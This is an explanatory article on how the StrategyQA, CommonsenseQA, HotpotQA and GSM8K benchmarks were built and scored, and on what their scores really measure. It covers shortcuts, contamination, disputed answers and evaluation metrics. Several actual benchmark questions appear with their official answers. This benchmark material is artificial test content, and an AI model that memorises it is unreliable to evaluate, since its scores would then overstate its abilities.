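# What StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA measure, and how they differ from arithmetic benchmarks

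## What the three question sets are and what they are said to test

StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA are sets of English questions with reference answers that researchers use to test language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Academic teams released the three sets between 2018 and 2021. A question set with a fixed scoring rule is called a *benchmark*. Researchers put every test question to a model and publish the share it answers correctly. They cite results on these three benchmarks as evidence that a model can apply everyday knowledge or combine several facts, and often report them beside results on arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Some writers describe the contrast as one between "conceptual" and "procedural" reasoning, terms from research on how children learn mathematics.

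### One question from each set

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) presented 12,247 multiple-choice questions, each with five options and no text to read first. One question is "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?", and the options are waterfall, bridge, valley, stream and bottom. The right answer is bridge, which a person can pick by knowing that bridges pass above the water and that anyone standing in a waterfall gets soaked. This is *commonsense knowledge*, the facts about places, causes, objects and social customs that adults share and seldom state. Talmor and colleagues point out that people rarely write such facts on the web because everyone already knows them, which makes them interesting to test in a system that learns from text.

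HotpotQA differs in supplying text with its questions. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, and most of them require facts from two articles. Their opening example comes with one paragraph on the Seattle rock band Mother Love Bone and another on the album *Return to Olympus*. The question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of *Apple*. A reader learns from the first paragraph that this was the singer, Andrew Wood, and from the second that he was also the lead singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer. A question whose intended solution combines two or more separate facts is a *multi-hop question*, and each fact used is one *hop*. Wood, whom the question never names, is the *bridge entity*, the link between the facts. Yang and colleagues also marked the *supporting facts*, the sentences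 that a reader needs, which here are five out of eight.

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that includes the one in the title. To answer that question, a solver needs to know roughly when Aristotle lived and when the laptop appeared, and then compare the dates. It is therefore a multi-hop question too, although its wording mentions neither date. Geva and colleagues contrast it with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", which requires the same steps but spells them out. The shorter version is an *implicit question*, meaning that the solver must work out which facts matter before looking for them. Each question in the set comes with a *decomposition*, a list of simpler questions that together answer the original by the intended route.

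The arithmetic set in the comparison comes from OpenAI. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes its roughly 8,500 problems. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a short one, in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total. Half of 48 is 24, and 48 + 24 = 72. Cobbe and colleagues say the solutions take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. The text gives nearly all the quantities, leaving out only minor facts such as the number of days in a week.

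### How an answer earns its score

StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA are easy to mark because each answer is one of a few fixed choices and the score is plain accuracy. But guessing alone gives an accuracy, called the *chance level*, of 20% on CommonsenseQA and about 50% on StrategyQA, whose makers balanced yes and no answers during collection. A score of 60% is therefore forty points above chance on CommonsenseQA but only about ten points above it on StrategyQA.

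Most HotpotQA answers are short phrases, such as a person's name or a date. Guessing earns next to nothing there, but somebody has to decide what counts as the same phrase. Researchers use two scores. *Exact match* is 1 if the model's answer and the reference are identical text, and 0 otherwise; Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe it as a strict test that suits questions with one definite answer. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It combines *precision*, the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, with *recall*, the share of the reference's words that the model's answer contains:

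F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "pygmy chimpanzee" and the model answers "chimpanzee". The answer's one word occurs in the reference, so precision is 1. It is one of two reference words, so recall is 1/2. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, while exact match is 0. The partial credit seems fair here, but less so if the model answers "pygmy marmoset", a small monkey, and gets an F1 of 0.5 for the word "pygmy". A model that answers "bonobo", the usual name for the pygmy chimpanzee, gets zero on both scores.

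GSM8K answers are scored only on whether the final number matches the reference, which is occasionally wrong. In one of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 sodas, leaving 14 of the 36. The printed solution includes an extra 3, which makes the total 25 and the answer 11, so a model that does the sum correctly would be marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain errors this serious. Such errors have little effect on a middling score, but they could account for a good part of the remaining errors for a model that gets nearly everything right.

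### When a right answer misleads

None of these scores depends on how the model reached its answer. Many models first write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigate through Enigmatic Labyrinth A Survey of Chain of Thought Reasoning*, describe it as splitting a hard problem into manageable steps that a user can inspect. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some of their model's solutions reached the right number through flawed reasoning, but their method still labelled those solutions correct. A model may also combine facts inside its network without writing any steps, which is called *latent reasoning*. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues calls this "implicit reasoning", which is easy to confuse with StrategyQA's implicit questions, whose wording leaves out the steps needed to answer them.

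A *shortcut* is a cue that lets a model find the right answer without the reasoning the question was meant to require. Talmor and colleagues cite an older benchmark, the Story Cloze Test, in which a model chooses the better of two endings for a short story. Models did well even when they saw only the endings, because something in the way people wrote the false endings revealed that they were false.

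*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in what a model was trained on or can look up. Its signs are often ambiguous. The survey *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022) shows ChatGPT solving a GSM8K problem in the same layout as the reference solutions, with no examples to copy from, and suggests that GSM8K may have been in the training data. That is plausible, but a single problem is weak evidence, and the model could have learned the layout from GSM8K's roughly 7,500 published training problems without seeing any test questions.

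Shortcuts and contamination both affect *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. A question set can have poor construct validity because models pass it without the ability, or because models that have the ability fail, as when a model that knows about apes is marked wrong for writing "bonobo".

### Where "conceptual" and "procedural" come from

Several pairs of terms for kinds of mathematical knowledge were in use before the 1980s. Star and Stylianides, in *Procedural and Conceptual Knowledge*, trace the popularity of the terms "conceptual knowledge" and "procedural knowledge" to a 1986 book edited by James Hiebert. In its opening chapter, Hiebert and Lefevre compared their distinction with older ones, including the psychologist John Anderson's declarative and procedural knowledge and the philosophers' "knowing that" and "knowing how to". They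 wrote that theirs drew on all of these but was synonymous with none. They treated conceptual knowledge as richly connected knowledge. Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015), in *Not a One-Way Street*, report that researchers have since largely dropped that criterion, because it describes the quality of a person's knowledge, while the terms should distinguish types of knowledge.

Under the later definition, conceptual knowledge is knowledge of abstract and general principles. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of series of steps toward a goal, and it usually comes from practice on particular types of problem. Psychologists test conceptual knowledge with fairly unfamiliar tasks, so that pupils have no ready method and must work from the principle. They test procedural knowledge with types of problem that pupils have solved before. For example, a child who understands that the two sides of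 an equals sign must balance can find the missing 7 in 6 + 3 + 4 = 6 + __ without having seen a similar problem, while a child who has practised such problems can apply a rule.

Improving one kind of knowledge can also improve the other. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment in which some children had a very brief lesson on the procedure for problems like this one, some had a lesson on the concept, and some had none. The procedure lesson improved children's grasp of the concept, and the concept lesson improved their procedural knowledge. Good performance on one kind of task is therefore no sign that the other kind of knowledge is missing. Whether a task is procedural or conceptual also depends on how familiar the problem is to the learner, so it is awkward to apply either label to a whole question set.

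Talmor and colleagues define CommonsenseQA by commonsense and background knowledge, Yang and colleagues define HotpotQA by multi-hop reasoning, and Geva and colleagues define StrategyQA by the strategy that a solver must infer. None of them calls their question set "conceptual". The closest description comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who mention the "conceptual simplicity" of GSM8K, meaning that its problems need no ideas beyond early algebra.

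The term "procedural" was borrowed from outside, and the term it is contrasted with changed along the way. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) contrast it with facts. They looked for the training documents that most influenced two models' answers and found that a document that mattered for one simple mathematical question often mattered for others of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated a method in formulae or code. For factual questions, the influential documents were mostly different for each question.

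Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, applied the declarative/procedural distinction to benchmarks. They had GPT-4 split the reasoning behind each question into independent facts and a general plan free of specific facts. Then they gave other models the facts or the plan as a hint and measured how far the error rate fell. On GSM8K the plan helped more than the facts (5.14 against 2.15 on their scale), as the usual label would suggest. The plan also helped more on CommonsenseQA (1.17 against −0.06), which is odd if questions about everyday life mainly test whether a model has the facts. The order of these scores is more reliable than their size, because the formula divides the fall in errors by the original error rate and so cannot exceed 1, yet some of the scores do, and the paper does not explain their scale. Neither StrategyQA nor HotpotQA was among the 13 datasets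 in the experiment.

### One set, several categories

Researchers who avoid the conceptual/procedural labels also classify the sets differently. Chu and colleagues list StrategyQA under commonsense reasoning, while the 2025 survey by Li and colleagues lists it under multi-hop question answering. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025), published two months before Li's survey, also lists StrategyQA under commonsense, so the dates do not explain the difference. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) puts HotpotQA in another category.

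| Work | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | commonsense | commonsense | not listed | mathematical |
| *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* | not listed | commonsense | open-domain question answering | arithmetic |
| *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* | commonsense | not listed | not listed | arithmetic |
| Li and colleagues (2025 survey) | multi-hop | commonsense | multi-hop | mathematical and programming |

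Part of the trouble is that the headings describe different things. "Commonsense" describes the knowledge a solver draws on, "multi-hop" describes the structure of the solution, and "open-domain" means that the answer may lie anywhere in a large body of text. StrategyQA fits the first two, and Chu and colleagues describe it as "multi-hop commonsense reasoning" in the same table where they list it under commonsense.

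These question sets also overlap with arithmetic benchmarks in the skills they require. *STaR* (2022) describes GSM8K as a mixture of arithmetic and commonsense skills. *Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that a solver needs common sense to infer the steps of a word problem, and adds that many StrategyQA questions need basic mathematics, for example to tell whether one date falls before another. The Aristotle question is one of these. Some HotpotQA questions also ask which of two people is older, so a solver who has found both birth dates still has to compare them.

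The name of a category is therefore a poor guide to what a score on one of these sets depends on. It is more useful to ask what a model must be able to do to score well on each set.

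## CommonsenseQA: choosing between related everyday concepts

Each CommonsenseQA question has four wrong options, which make the set hard. Talmor and colleagues took most of them from concepts with the same relation to the question's subject as the right answer, so that a vague sense of which concepts go together would not be enough to answer correctly.

### Building the questions

Talmor and colleagues started from ConceptNet, a public database that stores everyday knowledge as a network of concepts, each a word or short phrase. An entry is a *triplet* of two concepts and the labelled relation between them. For example, (gambler, CapableOf, lose money) means that a gambler can lose money. They kept 236,208 of ConceptNet's 32 million triplets, less than 1%. They dropped loose relations such as RelatedTo and well-studied ones such as IsA, which left 22 relations. They also dropped any triplet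 in which a concept was not English or was longer than four words, or in which the two concepts had nearly the same spelling.

Next they looked for three triplets with the same starting concept, the *source concept*, and the same relation. For example, ConceptNet links river to waterfall, bridge and valley through the relation AtLocation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw all four concepts and wrote one question for each linked concept. Every question had to mention the source concept, and only one of the three linked concepts could be a correct answer.

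This rule makes the writer add detail that separates the concepts. For "bridge", the question is where on a river someone could watch falling water without getting wet. For "waterfall", it is where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The day has to be sunny because in the rain any spot would do. For "valley", the worker described someone crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body, and asked where that person was. Talmor and colleagues also told workers to avoid words that give away the answer, such as "open" when the answer is "door".

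The worker then added two more wrong options to each question, bringing the total to five. One was another concept that ConceptNet links to the source concept by the same relation. The worker made up the other, which had to look plausible but be easy for a person to dismiss. For the cup question, the added options were pebble and mountain.

Two workers from a separate group tried each question, and Talmor and colleagues kept it if at least one chose the official answer, even if the other disagreed. This check removed 15% of the questions. The dataset shrank by more than that, from 16,242 questions to 12,247, perhaps because the team also rejected workers whose questions failed the check more than a quarter of the time.

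The version that researchers use is slightly smaller, with 12,102 questions. TAU NLP's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard*, the public ranking of results, also lists a discontinued earlier version with 9,500 questions and three options each. The ranking carries a warning about programs that consult ConceptNet. Four of the five options come from that database and a worker wrote the fifth, so a program that looks them up may be able to discard the fifth and raise its chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%. Talmor and colleagues stopped accepting such entries.

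ConceptNet also shaped what the questions are about. Almost half (47.3%) were written from its AtLocation relation, and another 17.3% from Causes. Workers did not see the relation, so some questions are about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from AtLocation but concerns a social custom. When Talmor and colleagues analyzed 100 questions, they judged that 41% needed knowledge of which things are found near each other, 23% needed cause and effect, and 15% needed social conventions. A typical question drew on one or two such kinds of knowledge. Ten of the 122 question writers wrote more than 85% of the set, so the wording largely reflects how those ten people write.

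### The 2018 results and where the difficulty lay

The best model in the original paper was BERT-large, a Google language model that Talmor and colleagues trained further on CommonsenseQA's training questions. It got 55.9% right, and OpenAI's first GPT model got 45.5%. To measure human performance, the team had five new workers answer each of 100 randomly chosen questions and took the majority vote, which was right 88.9% of the time. Voting cancels out individual mistakes, so a person working alone would probably have scored somewhat lower.

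The team also tried to help models with web text. They searched Google for each question with each answer option and gave a reading model 500 result snippets per question. It scored 32.0%, slightly worse than a comparable model without snippets. The reading model was weak by later standards, so this result is only modest evidence that the web lacks the relevant facts.

Replacing the four hard wrong options with random ConceptNet concepts raised BERT-large's accuracy from 55.9% to 92.3%. The questions and right answers stayed the same, so the 36-point gap came entirely from the wrong options.

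With random options, a question about a river might offer "bridge" alongside "lawyer", "lamp" and "gossip magazine", so a solver needs only to know that rivers and bridges go together. With the original options, everything on the list goes with rivers, and the solver has to use details in the question, such as falling water and staying dry. Even a much simpler program, which compares averaged representations of the words in the question and the option, scored 74.8% after training with random options, up from 31.5% with the original ones. BERT-large, then, could already associate the right concepts in 2018, and its errors came mostly from failing to tell apart concepts that all fitted the topic. It is unclear from this experiment whether BERT-large lacked the finer facts, such as that a bridge keeps a person above the water, or had them and failed to apply them.

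Talmor and colleagues divided the questions into training, development and test sets in two ways. The random split assigns each question by chance, so one river question may land in the training set and another in the test set. The question-concept split keeps all questions about a source concept together, so the test set contains only source concepts that were not used in training. Trained models did about five points better on average on the question-concept split, where BERT-large reached 63.6%. The team's explanation is that a model trained to connect river with waterfall will wrongly choose waterfall again when the right answer is bridge. They made the harder random split the official one, and the 55.9% comes from it.

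In an analysis of 100 development questions, BERT-large scored 77.7% where surface clues hinted at the answer, as in "If someone laughs after surprising them they have a good sense of what?" (humor). Its accuracy fell to 23.8%, barely above chance, where the answer had to meet several conditions and a wrong option met only one. For example, the answer to "What can you use to store a book while traveling?" is suitcase, but a wrong option, the Library of Congress, also stores books. The figures for the smaller categories are unreliable. The 42.8% on questions involving negation or opposites, for instance, comes from about seven questions.

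Talmor and colleagues called another category "bad granularity", in which the right answer was more specific than one of the wrong ones. BERT-large scored 35.4% on these questions, which made up 31% of the sample. One example is "Where may you be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop?" The official answer is "Iowa", and "town" is marked wrong, though most people would choose it. Some of the errors in this category may well be due to faults in the dataset rather than the model.

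### Which facts count as common sense

Another question in the error analysis asks how many hours there are in a day. Every adult knows this, but reference books also state such facts, and researchers disagree about whether they are commonsense knowledge.

*What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects competing definitions of the term. The makers of ConceptNet defined it broadly, including the millions of basic facts most people know. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, gave the example that London is in the south of England. Douglas Lenat, who led a long effort to write common sense down in a form computers could use, defined it more narrowly. He meant facts that textbooks and encyclopedias are unlikely to print and that would sound confusing or insulting if said to another person, such as that people must be awake to eat.

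Do and colleagues took the narrower view. They separated commonsense knowledge from "referenced knowledge", which covers definitions, laws, scientific findings and facts about particular named things. Under this scheme, "mountains are high" is commonsense knowledge and "Mount Fuji is 3,776 metres high" is referenced knowledge. After three hours of training, three postgraduate researchers, each with at least a year's experience in the field, sorted 100 random questions from CommonsenseQA's development set. By majority vote, 27% needed referenced knowledge (95% confidence interval ±9 percentage points). The three agreed fairly well (kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

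The interval accounts for which 100 questions were sampled, but not for the choice of definition, which matters more. Under the broad definition, hardly any of the 27% would be out of place. Talmor and colleagues listed scientific facts among the things people draw on when answering questions, and they took their concepts from a database built on the broad definition. The estimate is a good reason for caution about treating a CommonsenseQA score as a measure of unwritten knowledge, but it shouldn't be read as an error rate.

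The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose survey of commonsense benchmarks prompted the study, distinguishes commonsense from encyclopedic and expert knowledge, but he calls the boundaries "extremely vague" and thinks that trying to make them precise would be wasted effort. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their finding concerns the type of knowledge a question draws on, and that applying a textbook fact could still require common sense.

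The definition would affect scores if models did much better on one type of question than the other. Do and colleagues extended the sorting to 300 questions and tested four models. Gemini-Pro got 75.5% of the commonsense questions and 80.6% of the referenced ones right. The gap was about seven points for LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and one point for ChatGPT. They concluded that commonsense questions are harder for models. But the published percentages fit a split of 233 commonsense and 67 referenced questions, and four more mistakes among those 67 would have erased Gemini-Pro's gap. The other models answered the same 67 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The larger sample puts the share of referenced questions at about 22%, which is within the original interval but below its middle.

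### Official answers that people dispute

A question can clearly be about common sense and still have a poor official answer. One question in the river group describes a wader with wet feet and a dry body. The official answer is that the wader is in a valley, but they could at least as easily be near the bank, which is one of the wrong options.

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) measured how often people find another option more plausible than the official answer. They took 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from Social IQa, a set of three-option questions about how people feel and act in short everyday scenes. Raters saw a question with only one of its options and scored that option's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each option, and nobody rated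 two options of the same question, for 5,000 ratings in all. In 22.4% of the questions in each set, or 28 of 125, the option with the highest average rating was not the official answer.

The researchers then read the disputed questions and found that most had a visible fault, usually an ambiguous question or an option that did not fit its wording. One asks what friends might do plenty of when they get together to watch a film. The options include having fun, passing time and enjoying stories, which are all reasonable answers. Another asks what someone must do if their captain dies at sea, and the options are crossing the street, crossing the road, having a party, experiencing life and "man crew". The researchers also read 28 undisputed questions in the same way, and most had no prominent fault. The ratings therefore seem to identify bad questions, not just hard ones.

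The same study partly supports CommonsenseQA. When Palta and colleagues showed people each question with all its options and asked for the best one, the majority choice matched the official answer in over 87% of cases. This is close to the 88.9% that Talmor and colleagues had found on different questions with different people. Rating options one at a time is a slightly unfair test of this set, because workers wrote the questions to separate the options from one another. An answer that seems only likely by itself may be clearly the best of the five. All the raters lived in the United States, so the results don't show how much the official answers depend on local custom.

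A reasonable estimate is that careful people would not reliably choose the official answer to between an eighth and a fifth of the questions. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *VarBench*, list only 29 CommonsenseQA questions with doubtful options, but they found these while checking new options for the questions and were not auditing the old ones.

Disputed questions lower models' scores more than people's. GPT-4 agreed with the official answer on 92.0% of the undisputed CommonsenseQA questions, nearly the same as the human figure of 92.6%. On the disputed questions, it scored 59.3%, compared with 70.4% for people. Its overall score was 84.3%, and the percentages imply that 11 of its 18 errors were on disputed questions. Someone who saw only the overall score would have concluded that GPT-4 still lacked a good deal of everyday knowledge.

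A larger audit of Social IQa supports this. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, checked all 1,954 of its development questions by hand and found faults in 576 (29.5%). With those questions removed, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 81% to 90% and that of OpenAI's o1 from 80% to 92%. They used models' wrong answers as leads when looking for faults, which may have inflated the gain a little. Nobody has checked CommonsenseQA this thoroughly, but in the smaller study it had the same share of disputed questions as Social IQa.

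### Scores in 2026

By 2024, small models that anyone could download had reached the human score. Qian and colleagues measured 87.8% for one of them, OpenChat 3.5, on the validation set (also called the development set), because the test answers are not public. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for much newer models on 200 questions.

| Model | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with written reasoning |
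|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 86.5% | not tested |
| GPT-6-Luna | 86.5% | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.0% | 85.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | not tested | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Jev | 89.0% | does not write text |
| SII-Decision-27B | 91.0% | does not write text |

The last two are what Duan and colleagues call decision models, which choose directly among listed options. They built SII-Decision-27B themselves by training Qwen3.8-27B to immediately give the answers it would otherwise reach by reasoning.

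With 200 questions, a score near 87% has a margin of error of about five points either way. The larger models' best and worst results with reasoning, 90.5% and 85.0%, are 11 questions apart. These scores are also about the same as those of OpenChat 3.5 and GPT-4 two years earlier, although the tests used different questions and prompts. The lack of improvement seems specific to CommonsenseQA, since GPT-6-Luna scored 95.5% in the same study on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

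The disputed answers explain much of it. If 22.4% of questions are disputed, a model that answered every undisputed question correctly and agreed with the official answer on 70.4% of the disputed ones, as people did, would score 77.6 + 0.224 × 70.4, or about 93%. A model with a flawless grasp of everyday life would therefore score only a few points higher than the models in the table, and the difference could be within the margin of error.

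The disputed questions can also hide real differences between models. In the tests by Palta and colleagues, GPT-4 beat Yi 9B, a much smaller model, by nearly seven points on the undisputed CommonsenseQA questions. On all the questions, its lead shrank to less than two points because Yi 9B happened to match the official answer on four more disputed questions than GPT-4 did, which is not good evidence of better common sense.

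If the ratings are a fair guide, scores above 93% would need an explanation other than common sense. A model could agree with an answer that most people reject because of contamination, or because ten workers wrote most of the set and some of their habits may reveal the answer marked correct, even without the question. The model could also be right where the raters were careless.

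## HotpotQA: combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs

Wikipedia contains almost every fact needed to answer a HotpotQA question, so the dataset tests little of the unwritten knowledge that CommonsenseQA relies on. A solver has to find two paragraphs and combine their facts. These are separate skills, and how much each one affects the score depends on how much text the solver has to search.

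### From linked articles to questions

Yang and colleagues first gave Mechanical Turk workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but most sets did not lend themselves to a sensible multi-hop question. They then used Wikipedia's links to pair paragraphs. From an October 2017 copy of the English Wikipedia, they extracted the links in the first paragraph of every article, because first paragraphs hold many facts worth asking about. These links formed a *directed graph*, a network of one-way connections, with an arrow from article *a* to article *b* if the first paragraph of *a* links to *b*.

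The article a link points to often works as a bridge entity, as Thom Yorke's does in a question about when the singer of Radiohead was born. Some links are useless for this purpose. Thousands of articles link to a country without having much else in common with it, and few workers can write a question about IPv4, a technical standard for internet traffic. The team therefore tried sample article pairs from 591 categories of popular pages and kept the categories that often allowed a multi-hop question. Workers saw the first paragraph of each article in a pair and wrote a question that needed both paragraphs.

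The procedure produced a bridge pair three times out of four. Otherwise, it drew two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and the worker wrote a question comparing them. One such question asks whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Some comparison questions have yes/no answers so that a solver needs both articles. Yang and colleagues give the example of Iron Maiden and AC/DC. The Iron Maiden article alone is enough to answer which of the two is from the UK, but a solver needs both articles to answer whether they are from the same country.

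Workers also marked the supporting facts for each question, which are five sentences in the Mother Love Bone example. In the first hop, the solver finds Andrew Wood's name. The second hop requires two sentences from the paragraph on *Return to Olympus*. One calls Wood the lead singer of "the band" that made the album, and the sentence before it identifies the band as Malfunkshun.

One weakness of the example is that a reader who saw only the *Return to Olympus* paragraph could make a good guess at Malfunkshun, because that paragraph mentions that Wood was later in Mother Love Bone and died in 1990. Later research measured how often one paragraph is enough to answer a question.

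### A test made of questions that a 2018 model missed

HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, which Yang and colleagues sorted by difficulty before choosing any for the test. A group of especially productive workers wrote more than 70% of the dataset, and the team read three to ten questions from each of them. If nearly all of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, the team put all of that worker's questions into an "easy" training set of 18,089 questions.

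The team then trained a reading model on part of the remaining questions and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts until they had tested it on every question. It answered 60% of them correctly and with high confidence, and these 56,814 became "medium" training questions. The team labelled the other 37,876 "hard" and split them at random into 15,661 further training questions, a development set and two test sets of 7,405 questions each. Hugging Face's *hotpot qa*, a public copy of the data, has 90,447 training questions, 117 fewer than the total of the published training counts.

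The first scores on HotpotQA were therefore low partly by design, because the test left out questions that a similar model could already answer. The filter did not favor questions that need more reasoning. In samples the team checked by hand, 92.0% of the development questions needed more than one hop, compared with 93.3% of the medium ones. Such a filter probably also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because models fail those too.

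Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from the development and test sets by the reasoning they require.

| What the solver has to do | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a bridge entity, then find a fact about it | 42% | Which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for |
| Compare two things | 27% | Whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members |
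| Find the one thing that meets several conditions | 15% | Which former Pittsburgh Pirates player had the nickname "The Cobra" |
| Infer a property of the subject through a bridge entity | 6% | Which city a Marine unit is in, given the air station where it is based |
| Combine more than two supporting facts in another way | 2% | Which other towns merged into the ward that gave a camera shop its name |
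| Read one paragraph | 6% | |
| Nothing, because the question has no answer in the text | 2% | |

With a sample of 100, the true share of single-hop questions could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. The classification also depends on the reader noticing every easier route to an answer, and the Mother Love Bone example shows how easy it is to miss one.

### Two settings

In the *distractor setting*, the solver gets ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the ones the question came from, and the other eight are distractors. Yang and colleagues found the distractors by searching Wikipedia for paragraphs that share words and word pairs with the question, giving more weight to rarer ones. So a question about a Seattle rock band tends to come with paragraphs about other bands, which the solver cannot dismiss by topic.

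In the *full-wiki setting*, the solver gets only the question and has to search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them, so the test also covers *retrieval*, or finding relevant text. The two settings have separate test questions because anyone who had the ten paragraphs for a question would know that they included the two needed ones.

### Scoring the evidence along with the answer

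Besides the answer, a system can submit the sentences it considers supporting facts. Their precision is the share of the submitted sentences that workers had marked, and their recall is the share of the marked sentences that the system submitted. Yang and colleagues combine these with the answer's precision and recall by multiplication:

joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision

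joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" and submits four sentences, three of which are among the five marked ones. The answer is perfect, so joint precision is 3/4, joint recall is 3/5 and joint F1 is 0.67. If the system had answered "Malfunkshun band", answer precision would have been 1/2, which would lower joint precision to 0.375 and joint F1 to 0.46. Joint F1 is zero if the answer is wrong or if the system submits none of the marked sentences. The published figure is the average over all questions.

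Joint F1 is a poor guide to whether the evidence explains the answer. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) gives an example in which a system answers correctly and returns one of the two marked sentences plus an irrelevant one. Its joint F1 is 0.5, but the missing sentence is the one that contains the answer, so a user can't check whether the answer is right. The paper also introduces models that tie the answer more closely to the returned sentences. Their joint F1 was between 49.0 and 50.7, below the 52.5 of the model they were based on, but people in a user study were better at telling whether their answers were right.

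### The 2018 results

Yang and colleagues tested a neural reading model typical of the time, which answered yes or no or copied a stretch of text from the paragraphs. In the distractor setting, its answer F1 was 59.0 and its joint F1 was 41.4. In the full-wiki setting, these scores were 34.4 and 17.9. A crowd worker's answer F1 was 91.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions.

That worker had written the question. The team compared the writer's answer with those of at least three other workers and counted the closest match. The writer had worked from the two needed paragraphs without having to find them, so 91.4 is a reasonable target for the distractor setting but does not measure how well a person would do by searching Wikipedia.

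Most of the drop between the settings came from retrieval. In the full-wiki setting, the same reading model received the same amount of text, but a search program chose the ten paragraphs, and only about 56% of the needed paragraphs were among them. Answer F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. A comparison question usually names both of its subjects, so a search on its words finds both articles. The Diamond Head Classic question, a bridge question, names a tournament but not the player, Buddy Hield, and Hield's own paragraph shares few words with the question.

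The distractor paragraphs lowered the score less. The model scored 63.6 on the development questions when it read only the two needed paragraphs, about five points more than when it read all ten. Given only the supporting sentences, it scored 67.0, still about 24 points below the crowd worker. So the 2018 model had a substantial reading problem even with perfect search.

Specialized systems closed much of this gap within a few years. On HotpotQA's official leaderboard, the best answer F1 is 85.0 in the distractor setting (August 2023) and 80.5 in the full-wiki setting (May 2021). The difference between the settings shrank from about 25 points to less than five.

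### A training ground for systems that search

The newest entry on HotpotQA's official ranking dates from June 2024. Researchers now use the dataset mostly to build and test *search agents*, language models that write search queries and read the results before answering. Many train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question repeatedly and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

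*CO-GRAFT* (2026) uses a common setup that combines HotpotQA's training questions with Natural Questions, a set built from real Google searches, and allows up to four searches per question. The agent earns a reward if its final answer is an exact match, plus a small bonus for following the required format. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses a similar setup for HotpotQA, with one search tool, five turns and a reward of 1 for an exact match.

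The *CO-GRAFT* reward does not use the supporting facts, so an agent gets the same credit whether it found both paragraphs or found only one and guessed correctly. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) argues against rewarding only the final answer, because an agent can reach a right answer with unnecessary evidence or a wrong one after some good steps. Its method compares several attempts at the same question and gives credit for finding facts that appear more often in the successful ones. *LoongReflect* (2026) addresses a related problem by keeping only training questions that need more than a single direct lookup.

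Other researchers use HotpotQA to test different abilities. *PARSER* (2026) uses it to test reading of long documents, and reports that training raised average accuracy from 74.4% to 84.6% for the small model Qwen3.5-4B and from 76.2% to 86.8% for the somewhat larger Qwen3.5-9B. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, use it to study whether one language model can use another's notes. They had 159 test questions after filtering, so a single question can change the score by more than half a percentage point, and small differences between methods mean little.

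Finding HotpotQA's paragraphs has become fairly easy. In *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (2026), the best version of a search agent found 83.9% of the needed documents on HotpotQA but only 65.7% on MuSiQue, a newer dataset whose questions take up to four hops.

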